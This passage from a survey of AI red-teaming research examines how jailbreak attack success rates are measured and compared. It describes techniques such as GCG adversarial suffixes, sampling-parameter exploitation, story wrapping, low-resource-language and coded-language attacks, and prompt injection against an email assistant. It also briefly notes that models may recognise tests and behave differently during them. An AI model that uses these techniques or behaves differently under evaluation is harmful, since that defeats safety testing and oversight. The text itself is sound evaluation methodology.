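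These symbols cover most of the seven parts of a threat model listed in the first section. D includes the adversary's goals, and C includes the adversary's knowledge, access and permitted means. The adversary and the assets have no symbols of their own, so whoever writes down s and D must already have considered both.

Testers never observe s or D directly, so they use a scorer in place of s and a finite list of prompts in place of D. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore set two requirements for comparing ASRs. *Conceptual coherence* means that the two estimands are worth comparing. *Measurement validity* means that each ASR accurately measures its estimand. A precise definition guarantees neither. One could define an unsafe response as any that contains the word "hibiscus" and measure that perfectly, but the result would have no bearing on safety.

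The argument applies only to red teaming that produces rates for comparison. A team that wants to prove that a break-in is possible needs one good example and no estimand. But most jailbreak studies report rates. *SoK*, a 2026 review, compared 28 benchmarks, frameworks and surveys and found that 20 of them judged attacks by attack success rate (ASR) alone.

### One response against 392

The main example is a comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. Huang and colleagues introduced Generation Exploitation, which leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model chooses its words. They compared it with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which adds a string of characters to the request and improves that string step by step. They reported an ASR of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for GCG.

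Generation Exploitation used 49 settings and drew 8 responses at each, so it had 392 responses to every request. A separate model picked the most promising one, and the scorer judged that. GCG spent 500 steps on its string and then got a single response. If each response succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of K responses succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^K

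If each independent try has a 0.01 chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 0.98. The same request would therefore almost certainly count as a success under the method that allows 392 tries and as a failure under the one that allows a single try. The reported gap may reflect a better attack or just more tries, and we can't tell which from the two figures. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would have counted GCG as successful if any of 392 of its 500 intermediate strings had worked.

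Either estimand can be appropriate, depending on the attacker. An attacker with a script and unlimited queries can take the best of 392 responses, but one who loses the account after a single suspicious request cannot. The defender has to decide which attacker to worry about, and the published comparison mixed the two.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested whether the settings made the model more vulnerable, as Huang and colleagues had concluded. They took the same 100 harmful requests and drew 49 responses to each request at each of the 49 settings. The success rate for a single response stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the replies are), but the rate for the best of 49 responses rose with temperature. This happened because a higher temperature lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from practically zero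 to slightly above zero, and a small chance per response becomes a much larger one over 49 responses.

Their other experiment, which repeated plain requests without any jailbreak, is more awkward for jailbreak research. Chu and colleagues had compared 17 jailbreak methods, each given about 50 tries per request, and a baseline that sent the plain request once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline scored 0.31. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0, and reached 0.83. Chu and colleagues' best jailbreak had scored 0.88 on that model, and most of the others below 0.6. The two teams used different scorers, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.88 means little. Still, a score below 0.6 with 50 tries is not evidence that a method's wording achieves anything that repeating the plain request would not.

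A temperature of 2.0 is unusually high. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) repeated 50 plain requests 100 times each on the same model at 0.8, the default in a popular program for running models. All 50 requests succeeded at least once according to a scorer that looked only for phrases of refusal. The share fell to 50% with a stricter scorer, a language model given written criteria, and to 42% in an informal check by hand. The test covers one small model, but it suggests that repetition also works at ordinary temperatures, though less often than the refusal-phrase scorer indicated.

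The same team reversed the ranking of two attack methods by changing how many responses each could use. On the open model Vicuna, a method that repeatedly rewrites the request scored 64% with up to 25 responses, while DeepInception, which wraps the request in a science-fiction story, scored 32% with one. When both could use up to five, DeepInception scored 66% and the rewriting method scored 16%. Nguyen and colleagues caution that the change also cut the rewriting method's starting points from five to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

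Even a single attack has no single success rate. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran an attack that teaches the model a secret code and then sends the harmful request in that code. They tried 36 versions on the open model Mistral 7B, varying the code and the number of teaching examples. The best version succeeded on 81% of requests and the average version on 16%, and every request fell to at least one version. They want researchers to publish all three figures, along with a measure of how unrepresentative the best one is:

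(best ASR − mean ASR) ÷ best ASR

The value here is 0.80, on a scale where 0 means that all versions do equally well. The proposal would make reporting more honest, but the 100% figure is itself a best-of-36 result. As in the argument about GCG, the natural comparison is with 36 repetitions of the best version, because some of the gain may come from the extra tries.

### Harmless prompts and mistaken scorers

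Even when two tests have comparable estimands, their ASRs can measure them poorly, for example because some prompts don't ask for anything prohibited. Chu and colleagues compiled 160 requests that were supposed to violate large AI companies' usage policies, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten requests about political activities, one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if answered, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Several only asked whether the model *could* do something, such as write campaign material. A model that answers such questions helpfully gets a worse safety score. The figure of 0.83 came from these prompts, so it is evidence about repetition and not about how dangerous Llama 2 is.

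The other weak point is the scorer. Let α be the true share of goals that the attacks achieve. The scorer correctly marks a fraction TPR of those as successes (the true positive rate), and wrongly marks a fraction FPR of the rest (the false positive rate). Adding the two groups gives the ASR that a tester should expect to see:

E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

A scorer can be equally accurate on two equally safe systems and still rank one above the other. In the paper's example, half of the attacks on each system actually succeed, and the scorer is right 80% of the time on both. The table shows this example for 100 goals, with error rates that follow from those figures.

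| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Goals the attacks truly met | 50 | 50 |
| Of these, marked as met | 38 | 45 |
| Goals the attacks did not meet | 50 | 50 |
| Of these, marked as met | 8 | 15 |
| Correct verdicts | 80 | 80 |
| Reported ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |

A buyer who read only the last row would choose System A for no good reason, because the scorer misses more real successes on A and raises more false alarms on B. This could easily happen in practice, since systems refuse in different styles and a scorer may handle some styles badly.

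Attack methods can mislead a scorer in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that sends requests in languages such as Zulu. It ranked first of eight attacks under the scorer that looked for refusal phrases and last under the stricter one. In 31 of 50 responses they examined, the model had only translated the request back into English, which is neither a refusal nor useful to a criminal.

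The more attempts an attacker gets, the more likely the scorer is to record a false success. If a scorer wrongly marks 1% of failed responses as successes and the attacker has 50 tries at each goal, a useless attack would appear to achieve 39.5% of its goals (1 − 0.99^50). This assumes that the mistakes are independent. A scorer that makes the same mistake on similar responses would produce fewer false successes.

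Statisticians can undo the bias if they know the error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the correction, which amounts to solving the equation above for α:

α = (ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

For System B this is (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30), and for System A it is (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ (0.76 − 0.16). Both equal 0.5. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that the same bias affects any evaluation in which one model grades another, so red teamers can borrow methods from that larger field. But they need error rates for each system and each attack, so people must label a sample of responses by hand. These labelers need a written success criterion, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak studies seldom provide one.

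### How much a clean test proves

A developer about to release a model often has the opposite kind of result to report, a test in which nothing went wrong. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how much such a result should reassure anyone. Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, compares two hypotheses about a model. Under one, it produces harmful output at an unacceptable rate p_u, and under the other at an acceptable rate p_s, which Kaur usually sets at half of p_u. If n independent prompts produce no harm, the likelihood ratio is

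Λ = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n

The likelihood ratio Λ is the probability of a clean result if the model is unacceptable, divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. Multiplying the prior odds that the model is unacceptable by Λ gives the odds after a clean result. A clean result is strong evidence of safety when Λ is near 0 and no evidence when Λ is 1.

AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, Λ is about 0.07, and someone who started with even odds should put the chance that the model is unacceptable at about 7%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is 0.77 and the chance falls only to about 44%.

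| Unacceptable harm rate | Λ after 520 clean prompts | Chance that a model with this rate passes all 520 | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.5% | 458 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 59.4% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 94.9% | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 1.00 | 99.5% | 460,514 |

The last column grows as fast as the harm becomes rarer, so any fixed budget runs out somewhere. Kaur calls the most that one result can shift belief within a budget its *evidential ceiling*. Let N be the largest number of prompts a tester can afford, r the ratio p_s/p_u, and τ the value that Λ must reach. The lowest harm rate at which a clean result can be good enough is approximately

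p_min ≈ −ln τ ÷ [N(1 − r)]

If a clean result on 100,000 prompts only has to halve the odds, the boundary is about 1.4 in 100,000. For rates below it, a clean result on any affordable list of prompts cannot certify a model. Kaur does not claim that the rate for help with biological weapons, for example, falls below the boundary, because nobody has measured such rates well. Two medical statisticians published the underlying bound in 1983 for trials in which no patient had a side effect.

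Kaur wrote the paper partly to defend benchmarks, and the first row of the table supports that defence. For common harms, an existing list of a few hundred prompts gives useful evidence. Kaur adds that at a 1% rate, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure. A model with a 1% failure rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure is also evidence for the lower rate. For rare harms, the single failure is the stronger evidence. If the question is whether a model can produce some output at all, one reproducible example nearly settles it, while clean results provide almost no evidence.

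Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) got partly around the boundary in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by replacing the pass or fail on each prompt with the probability that the prompt would produce a harmful response. They obtained this probability by sampling many responses or by using the probabilities the model assigns to its own words. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as the number of prompts grew, so the team fitted a line to the top ten and extended it. Forecasts of misuse from 900 prompts to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. This fits Kaur's theory that testers with a fixed budget can gain only by observing more about each trial. But Jones and colleagues assume that later prompts resemble the tested ones and that attackers do not adapt, so the method still depends on C and D.

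### Discrimination and independence

A harm rate depends on the tester's method as well as on the model. Kaur therefore restates the theory with two other probabilities: q₁, the chance that a procedure elicits harmful output from an unacceptable model, and q₀, the chance that it does so from an acceptable one. A single clean result multiplies the odds that the model is unacceptable by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

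Three hypothetical procedures each succeed 90% of the time against an unacceptable model. The first succeeds 10% of the time against an acceptable one, so a clean run, in which it finds nothing, cuts the odds that the model is unacceptable to a ninth of what they were. The second succeeds 85% of the time against an acceptable model, so a clean run cuts the odds only to two thirds, and five clean runs lower them slightly less than one clean run of the first procedure. The third succeeds 90% of the time against both, so a clean run doesn't change the odds at all. All three would report the same ASR of 0.90 against the unacceptable model, because an ASR against one model doesn't measure how well a procedure discriminates between acceptable and unacceptable models.

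The numbers are invented to show the structure, and real ones would be hard to get. Estimating q₁ requires a reference model known to have the dangerous capability, and estimating q₀ requires one known to be acceptable. Testers who disagree about the threat model will disagree about which models qualify.

All of these calculations assume independent trials, and red teaming often violates that assumption. Many benchmark prompts are variations on a few templates, so a model that refuses one will probably refuse its relatives. Survey statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of prompts by

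1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ measures how closely the outcomes within a family agree. With 25 prompts in a family and ρ of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, and AdvBench's 520 prompts would be worth about 153. At a 1% harm rate, Λ would then rise from 0.07 to roughly 0.46. The correction is approximate, but clustering always weakens a clean result.

A skilled human attacker violates the independence assumption more thoroughly. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial, and counting the messages as a hundred trials would greatly overstate the evidence. A second trial needs a fresh start, for instance by another person. A model that recognises tests and behaves differently during them presents a similar problem, because its good behaviour across prompts has a common cause.

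It can even be unclear what counts as a trial. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts had led its Claude 2 model to give a response worse than a standard refusal. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the report did not say how many of those were bad. Readers therefore can't calculate the share of responses that were bad, which is the rate that matters to users. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. Developers could report both numbers with almost no extra work, since they already have the data.

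Even if the trials were independent, they would support conclusions only about the kind of prompt tested. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. By two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the messages. But the messages came from ordinary users, and the benchmarks are supposed to imitate attackers, so the difference does not prove that the benchmarks are unrealistic. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. Until someone builds one, testers have to guess at the D that matters most.

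### Attempts to fix a common threat model

Researchers who attack image classifiers have shared a threat model for about a decade, which limits how far an attacker may alter a picture. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain why nothing similar has emerged for jailbreaks. Without the limit on images, replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog would count as an attack. A jailbreak has no original prompt to stay close to, and a harmful response is harmful whatever the prompt looked like. An attacker may tell a story, append gibberish or write a very long message, and some may also retrain the model. Counting any prompt that leads to harmful text as an attack would include trivial cases, such as asking the model to repeat a harmful passage.

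This explanation attributes the difficulty to the subject rather than to the youth of the field. Past proposals give it some support. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) observed that each new paper judged success in its own way, and called for threat models that define success clearly. *JailbreakBench* (2024), which proposed a common benchmark, acknowledged that there was no standard definition of a valid jailbreak. *JailMeter* (2026) still found that some studies scored toxicity and others harmfulness, by different methods.

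*JailMeter* proposes that a jailbreak succeeds when the model serves a malicious request as fully as it would serve a harmless one. This definition could serve as s and would rule out the back-translations from Zulu, but it leaves D and C open. It may also miss partial help, which could be all a well-informed attacker needs. *JailbreakBench* standardised more of the setup and distinguished white-box from black-box attackers. But Chouldechova and colleagues point out that two tests can mislead even when their setups are identical, if the shared scorer makes different mistakes on different systems.

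The most developed attempt to limit the attacker comes from Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*. Their substitute for closeness to an original picture is closeness to ordinary text. From a collection of a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), they counted how often each token follows each other token. Such pairs are called bigrams, or n-grams with n = 2. The counts give a probability P for every pair, and a passage of eight tokens w₁ to w₈ then has a perplexity of

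[1/P(w₂|w₁) × 1/P(w₃|w₂) × … × 1/P(w₈|w₇)]^(1/7)

This number is small for common pairs and large for unusual ones. An attack counts only if the number stays below 38,276 for every stretch of eight tokens in the prompt, a limit that 99.9% of ordinary text meets. The attacker may use white-box access but gets only one message and one reply, and cannot remove the system's standing safety instructions or write the beginning of the model's answer.

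They then adapted five known attacks to stay within the limit and ran them on ten models with 300 harmful requests. Without this change, the limit would have blocked nearly all the prompts from the two attacks that add strings of odd characters. The stronger of these, a random search, still averaged an ASR of 0.82 after being adapted, down from 0.89. The other, GCG, fell from 0.28 to 0.24. PAIR, which uses another language model to write fluent prompts, stayed at 0.13. The shared threat model was useful here because it showed that a gibberish attack was by far the strongest of the five, although many researchers had dismissed such attacks as impractical because a simple filter would catch them. The random search may still not be the best tool for comparing models. Without the limit, it scored at least 0.94 against eight of the ten, so its scores barely distinguished those eight.

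The threat model excludes multi-turn conversations and instructions hidden in documents. It measures the attacker's computing effort but does not cap it, and each attack kept its own stopping rule. Success still depends on a scorer, and Boreiko and colleagues remark that a perfect scorer would be equivalent to solving the jailbreak problem. The filter relies on mostly English text. It rejected 0.3% of the study's harmful requests in English but 69% of the same requests in Finnish and 60% in Hungarian, so an attacker who writes plain Finnish would often fall outside the threat model. Fluency matters to an attacker only if the defender filters for it, so this limit, like the one on image changes, poorly describes many real attackers.

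Researchers disagree about whether such limits are worth having. One view is that the field has dropped toy problems because it is finally dealing with real security, where nobody limits the attacker. Rando and colleagues accept that showing a real system is vulnerable has value even without an exact definition of harm. For scientific progress, however, they recommend narrow problems with firm rules, such as jailbreaks that may only add a fixed-length prefix. They admit that even the image problem remains unsolved after ten years, but researchers can at least tell that it is unsolved. Boreiko and colleagues also credit the common threat model for images with much of the progress in that field, but add that it held back work on other kinds of threat.

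Prompt injection may suit firm rules better than jailbreaks do. As with the email assistant, a simple rule can often settle s without debate about what counts as harmful, although the attacker can still use any wording.

The formal work does not require the whole field to share one threat model. Comparing two attack success rates requires comparable estimands. Researchers could meet that condition with a dozen threat models, each for its own problem, if they state which one they are using.

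### What the formulas cannot choose

Someone has to choose s, D and C before any of this mathematics applies. The choice of D alone can reverse a verdict, even when every calculation is correct, because different choices reflect different concerns. For example, a model might always refuse to write fraudulent emails but always help with dangerous pathogens. If 999 in 1,000 hostile requests concern fraud, the rest concern pathogens, and D matches real traffic, then α is 0.001 and the model looks excellent. If D instead weights each request by the number of people it could kill, α is close to 1.

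Kaur's threshold τ has the same dependence. It equals 1 ÷ (L × O₀), where O₀ is the odds that the model is unacceptable before any testing and L is how many times worse it would be to release an unacceptable model than to delay an acceptable one. Two regulators who agree about every observation can therefore disagree about whether the testing was sufficient if they set L differently. Starting from even odds, a regulator who sets L at 10 needs 458 clean prompts at a 1% harm rate, and one who sets it at 100 needs 915. At a rate of 0.01%, they need 46,049 and 92,097.

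Once the company has decided which threats to the email assistant worry it, it can use statistics to work out how many test emails to send and how far to trust the scorer. Records of past incidents can help it choose those threats, since they show what attackers have tried, but it cannot use them to determine whether a leaked customer list would be worse than a deleted mailbox.

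## Reviews of the research literature, and the dispute over joining cybersecurity

Reviews of published studies suggest that red teamers often fail to state the threat model behind their results. Reviewers at Carnegie Mellon University concluded that AI red teams should join the older profession of cyber red teaming. Others in the field think AI is too different for that.

### Six exercises and 104 papers

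*Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, which Feffer, Sinha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon published in 2024, was an early attempt to establish what people meant by "red-teaming". They collected public accounts of six exercises on models such as GPT-4, Bing Chat and the first two versions of Claude, then sorted 104 research papers by the kind of risk each one studied and how it looked for it.

The six exercises had little in common. Some organisations tested once and others in several rounds. A few asked testers to focus on a specific concern, such as national security, but more asked for harmful behaviour in general. The testers included hand-picked experts, crowd workers, visitors to an event and language models. Two exercises ran for six or seven months before the model's release, while crowd workers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. The short sessions led some testers to keep returning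 to one type of harm because it was easy to produce, so they searched narrowly despite broad instructions.

Reporting varied just as much. Three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and in one case the developer released all 38,961 attacks. All six revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed, but none led the developer to hold back the model, and Feffer and colleagues often could not tell whether anyone had fixed what the testers found.

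The review of the papers separated *dissentive* risks, whose definition and seriousness people dispute, from *consentive* risks, which people agree are unacceptable in any context. Hate speech is a dissentive risk, and leaked private data is a consentive one.

| How the study looked for failures | Dissentive | Consentive | Both | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People wrote and judged the prompts | 15 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
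| AI models helped to write prompts or find errors | 23 | 7 | 10 | 2 | 42 |
| A search procedure altered a prompt until it worked | 12 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| An attack on one specific part, such as the training process | 19 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 28 |
| Total | 69 | 19 | 14 | 2 | 104 |

Two thirds of the papers dealt only with dissentive risks, which involve behaviour that may be acceptable in some settings. Feffer and colleagues thought this a poor use of effort, because it trains models to avoid such behaviour. They mention a model that would not explain how to buy a can of Coke. But their own distinction is hard to maintain. They class phishing messages as unacceptable in any situation, yet a company that trains its staff to recognise phishing needs examples to show them. They concede that real risks lie on a spectrum.

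The assumed attackers also varied widely between papers. Some could only send prompts, while others could poison the training data, use a lot of computing power to search for adversarial strings, or run a copy of the model without its safety training. Feffer and colleagues recommended that researchers state and defend their choice of attacker in each paper, and studying all of these is reasonable if they do.

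Some of the variety in the papers that Feffer and colleagues reviewed comes from their search terms, which included "jailbreak", so the sample probably contains papers that were not presented as red teaming. The public comments sent to NIST in response to a request on the subject are better evidence of confusion, because even companies with red-teaming experience asked for concrete guidance. Feffer and colleagues warned that offering red teaming as an answer to every regulatory concern "verges on security theater", and they listed questions for teams to answer before, during and after a test. These include whether the team's resources match the adversary's and who is responsible for the fixes. The findings describe the first wave of chatbots. OWASP's 2026 manual now covers much of the same material as the questions, but OWASP cannot make anyone publish the answers.

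### What the two kinds of red team report doing

In 2025 the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon, published *What Can Generative AI Red-Teaming Learn from Cyber Red-Teaming?* The review covers 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming, and records which stages of an engagement each paper mentions. An engagement is the whole job, from the first meeting with the client to the final report.

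According to Sinha and colleagues, no AI paper reported any of these four stages:

- pre-engagement, in which the team and the client agree on the scope and the rules
- scanning, in which the team looks for ways into the system
- vulnerability analysis, in which it works out which weaknesses an attacker could use
- the exploitation of a conventional software flaw

The cyber papers covered the stages better, but none of them described a team exploiting an AI component, whereas all 99 AI papers did. According to an August 2025 summary by the security company Adversa AI, published under the review's title, there were ten stages, and the AI papers covered six. The summary also reports that testers in 93 of the 99 AI papers tried only direct prompt attacks, and that only eight papers reported responsible disclosure, which means telling the developer about a flaw before making it public.

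These numbers are alarming as a description of AI red teams, but less so as a description of academic papers. A researcher who tries a jailbreak on a downloaded model has no client to negotiate with and no network to scan, so several stages don't apply. The clean split over AI components may also partly result from how the papers were sorted, because a paper about attacking an AI component would naturally be classified as AI, whoever carried out the attack. The dominance of direct prompts is harder to explain away, since researchers could have placed hidden instructions in emails or databases, as real attackers of an email assistant would, but mostly did not.

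Counting papers cannot show how common these gaps are in industry, because companies publish little of what their red teams do. At least one company, Microsoft, does not fit the pattern. In January 2025 it described how its AI red team had found a server-side request forgery in an application that used generative AI to process video. This is an old kind of software flaw that lets an outsider make a server send requests on the outsider's behalf. The same team had also used prompt injection to trick a model that reads images, so it was already testing for both conventional software flaws and attacks on models, which the two literatures treat separately. But Microsoft chose which cases to publish, and other companies' unpublished work could be better or worse than the papers. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked a full view of industry and that firms may use undisclosed methods.

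The Carnegie Mellon documents are also not independent. Sinha, Feffer and Heidari co-wrote the 2024 review, the SEI review and the later paper that calls for a merger. Their shared conclusion that AI red teaming lacks structure is therefore closer to one group's reading of the literature than to three separate findings.

### A larger search with a weaker sample

A review of automated red teaming from outside that group reaches a similar conclusion. For *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), who work at the technology services company Infosys, searched five databases for open-access computer science papers in English from 2022 to 2025 and kept 4,340 records. They conclude that the field is at an early stage and that researchers often tune their work to narrow benchmarks instead of realistic threat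 models.

The sample is too loose to support that conclusion. The Scopus search accepted any abstract containing at least one of 19 terms, including "automated", so a paper on automated timetabling would have qualified. Google Scholar returned 1.25 million results, of which Srivastava and colleagues kept 843. Many of the papers they kept mentioned standard image datasets, such as the handwritten digits of MNIST, but red-teaming benchmarks rarely appeared. They counted how often certain words occurred, but not how many studies had tuned their methods to a benchmark. Their finding about such tuning appears only in their discussion.

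The individual studies they cite are more persuasive. In one, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested recent defences against attackers who studied each defence and adapted to it. Their attack success rate (ASR) exceeded 90% against defences whose developers had reported rates near zero on fixed sets of attacks. The developers had defended against the attacks in the test set, but real attackers can use others. This study is a preprint. Srivastava and colleagues excluded the preprint server arXiv from their search because its papers have not been peer reviewed but, oddly, relied on many arXiv papers for their argument.

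They also propose that a tester of a bank's chatbot report one rate for attacks that concern banking and another for attacks that do not, since a single figure mixes the bank's own worries with everybody else's. In the notation of the previous section, this would make testers state at least part of D, the distribution of goals.

### The case for a merger

Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teaming should be a branch of cyber red teaming, mainly because attackers look for the easiest way in, whether through a model or through ordinary software. Components that are secure on their own can fail when connected. A company can also build a secure system around an unreliable model. For example, an email assistant that obeys hidden instructions does much less damage if it cannot send anything outside the company. A team that tests only the model would miss both possibilities.

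The other reason is to save effort. Cyber red teams have spent decades developing methods, ethics and institutions, and have already adapted them to the internet, cloud computing and networked devices. CISA's *AI Red Teaming* (2024), from the US government's cybersecurity agency, likewise urges AI evaluators not to duplicate existing work. But it places AI red teaming within software testing and evaluation in general, a much wider field than cyber red teaming, so even people who agree that AI should borrow from an older discipline do not all have the same one in mind. It also defines AI red teaming as work by a third party, which would exclude Microsoft's in-house team.

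Sinha and colleagues want AI teams to adopt three practices in particular. One is rules of engagement, which the team and the host organisation agree before the test. These set the scope, the threat model, the limits on what testers may do, the timetable for reporting and publication, and the testers' legal protection. For the email assistant, the rules might allow the team to send malicious messages to a test mailbox, forbid it to touch real customers' data, and give the company 90 days before the team publishes. Legal protection matters because the usage policies of leading AI developers often offer none to researchers who test in good faith.

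Rules of engagement would help with the lack of a standard because they require each host and team to agree on a threat model, even if it differs from the ones others use. If the team then published the rules with its results, readers could tell whether two attack success rates measured the same thing.

The second practice is using adversary profiles. Each profile describes the goals, resources and habits of a particular kind of attacker, whom the team imitates during the test. Cyber teams build profiles from intelligence on real intrusions and from records of activity on their own systems. AI teams lack a large public collection of real attacks, so a profile of a typical jailbreaker would rest largely on guesswork. Sinha and colleagues accept speculative profiles for researchers who study new techniques, but want the profiles to be realistic. Profiles do not help with the legal chatbot,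 because that case involves no attacker.

The third practice, coordinated disclosure, raises more difficult questions, which the next part takes up.

There is some evidence that testing whole systems finds attacks that a model-only test would miss. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes a war game at the SEI about a swarm of drones that guards a base's perimeter, with an AI agent that lets one person supervise the whole swarm. Both sides used a form of STPA-Sec, which starts from the losses the owner wants to prevent, such as injury or a failed mission. The analyst works back from each loss to the hazards that could cause it, then to the unsafe actions behind each hazard, and finally to the attacks that could cause those actions.

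The red team came up with 21 attacks. The defenders had failed to anticipate 11 of them, and 10 were at least partly successful. In one successful attack, the intruders create ambiguous signs of activity. The drones automatically investigate such signs, so a drone leaves its route and the intruders get past. This attack exploits what the system does when its computer vision model is unsure, so the intruders don't have to fool the model. Another attack, in which the intruders dress as friendly troops, failed because the defenders had given their own people machine-readable tags.

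The war game has two limits as an argument for the merger. Walsh and colleagues report no second team that attacked the same swarm by conventional methods, so we can't tell how much STPA-Sec contributed. They also did not run the attacks on real drones. For intruders wearing patterns designed to hide them from the vision model, the recorded outcome was that the attack would need testing. STPA-Sec also complicates both sides of the dispute because it adapts a method from safety engineering. Its users assume that accidents and attacks arise from the same design flaws and differ mainly in intent. That is close to Khlaaf's recommendation of hazard analysis, and it suggests that AI teams can learn to look at whole systems without the help of cyber red teams.

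### Flaws that nobody can patch

Opponents of the merger hold that AI systems and ordinary software are different in kind, so each needs its own red teams. Sinha and colleagues trace this view to proposals for separate centres to handle reports of AI flaws, and for separate bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to find flaws. They also cite an article from the security vendor TrojAI, which the Cloud Security Alliance also published as *AI Red Teaming Insights from the Front Lines of GenAI Security*. It describes AI red teaming as fundamentally different from traditional security work because it targets a model's behaviour, decisions and outputs instead of networks and software. On this view, adopting the structure of cybersecurity would hold AI red teaming back while the field is still changing quickly.

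The opponents' best evidence is that adversarial examples still have no general remedy, whereas a programmer can often repair a conventional vulnerability with a small change to the code. When a model fails, it is also often hard to find out why.

Sinha and colleagues reply that cybersecurity has unpatchable flaws too. Spectre is a family of flaws in modern processors that can let one program read another's private data. The Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between networks, is insecure by design and too entrenched to replace. In both cases engineers block the specific attacks they know about, make new ones harder to carry out, and add layers of defence. AI developers can do the same, and OWASP already gives similar advice on prompt injection. This is a good answer to the claim that cybersecurity cannot cope with permanent flaws.

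The cybersecurity approach works less well for disclosure. Usually, a researcher reports a flaw privately, the developer prepares a fix, and the researcher then publishes. If there is no fix, it is unclear what the researcher should wait for. Sinha and colleagues suggest longer timetables and involving more parties. The delay may give companies time to add filters, but it also keeps users from learning about a weakness that will still be there afterwards. The problem is worse for models with downloadable parameters, since the developer cannot repair copies that other people already have.

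They also suggest that teams treat an unpatchable flaw as a class and count each specific attack as a separate vulnerability. Conventional security catalogues both classes of flaw and specific vulnerabilities. But jailbreaks are easy to reword. Maple and colleagues tried the coded attack in 36 versions, and someone would have to decide whether to count those as one vulnerability or 36.

Nasr and colleagues found a way to make ChatGPT reveal its training data and notified OpenAI. According to Sinha and colleagues, OpenAI patched the flaw, but Google later released models that also had it, which better coordination might have prevented. The 2024 review is less favourable to OpenAI, reporting that it made changes only after the researchers published, 90 days after they had first reported the problem. The changes made the attack less likely to work, and new terms of use prohibited it. Both accounts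 support a system of deadlines and shared warnings. But a ban in the terms of use also applies to honest researchers, whom rules of engagement are supposed to protect legally. Feffer and colleagues regard even OpenAI's response as a rare exception. Other researchers reported jailbreaks to OpenAI and Anthropic, and most of the flaws persisted.

### Harms to people outside the agreement

Social harms are harder to fit into the merger than unpatchable flaws. Cyber red teams mainly look for harm to the organisation that invites them, such as lost money or a damaged reputation. A chatbot can also hurt its users or people who have never used it, for example by worsening someone's mental health. Sinha and colleagues accept this and advise teams to consult psychologists and sociologists about such risks, and chemists or virologists about weapons. They also want hosts to protect testers from disturbing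 material and offer them help recovering from it.

Sinha and colleagues propose that the host define the scope and desired outcomes, and that the red team put the host's goals first. Adding experts to the team does not change this arrangement. It is reasonable when the host would suffer most from a breach, as with the email assistant, but the host has less reason to include harms to others in the scope. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), a report that draws on 26 interviews and three public events, recommends organising public participation in red teaming so that it reflects communities' concerns. Majumdar and colleagues take a middle position, drawing on cybersecurity for their recommendations but calling for teams from several disciplines to examine how technical and social factors interact.

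The opponents have a point here, but addressing it does not require separate professions. Rules of engagement could cover harm to the public, and a cyber team with the right colleagues could test for it. Someone besides the developer would have to help write the rules, however. For a medical chatbot, a regulator or a patients' group could set part of the scope, though the developer has little incentive to agree to that. Feffer and colleagues suspected that internal teams might never recommend blocking a release because of conflicts of interest, and that outside teams would often lack the power to enforce such a recommendation.

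## Surveys and interviews: why few people can test machine-learning systems

The proposed merger with cybersecurity would add outside experts to teams that already need people who understand both models and networks. Surveys and interviews since 2020 suggest that few people understand both. They also describe companies that leave testing to junior staff, start it late and dislike the results, so better training would solve only part of the problem.

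### What a tester needs to know

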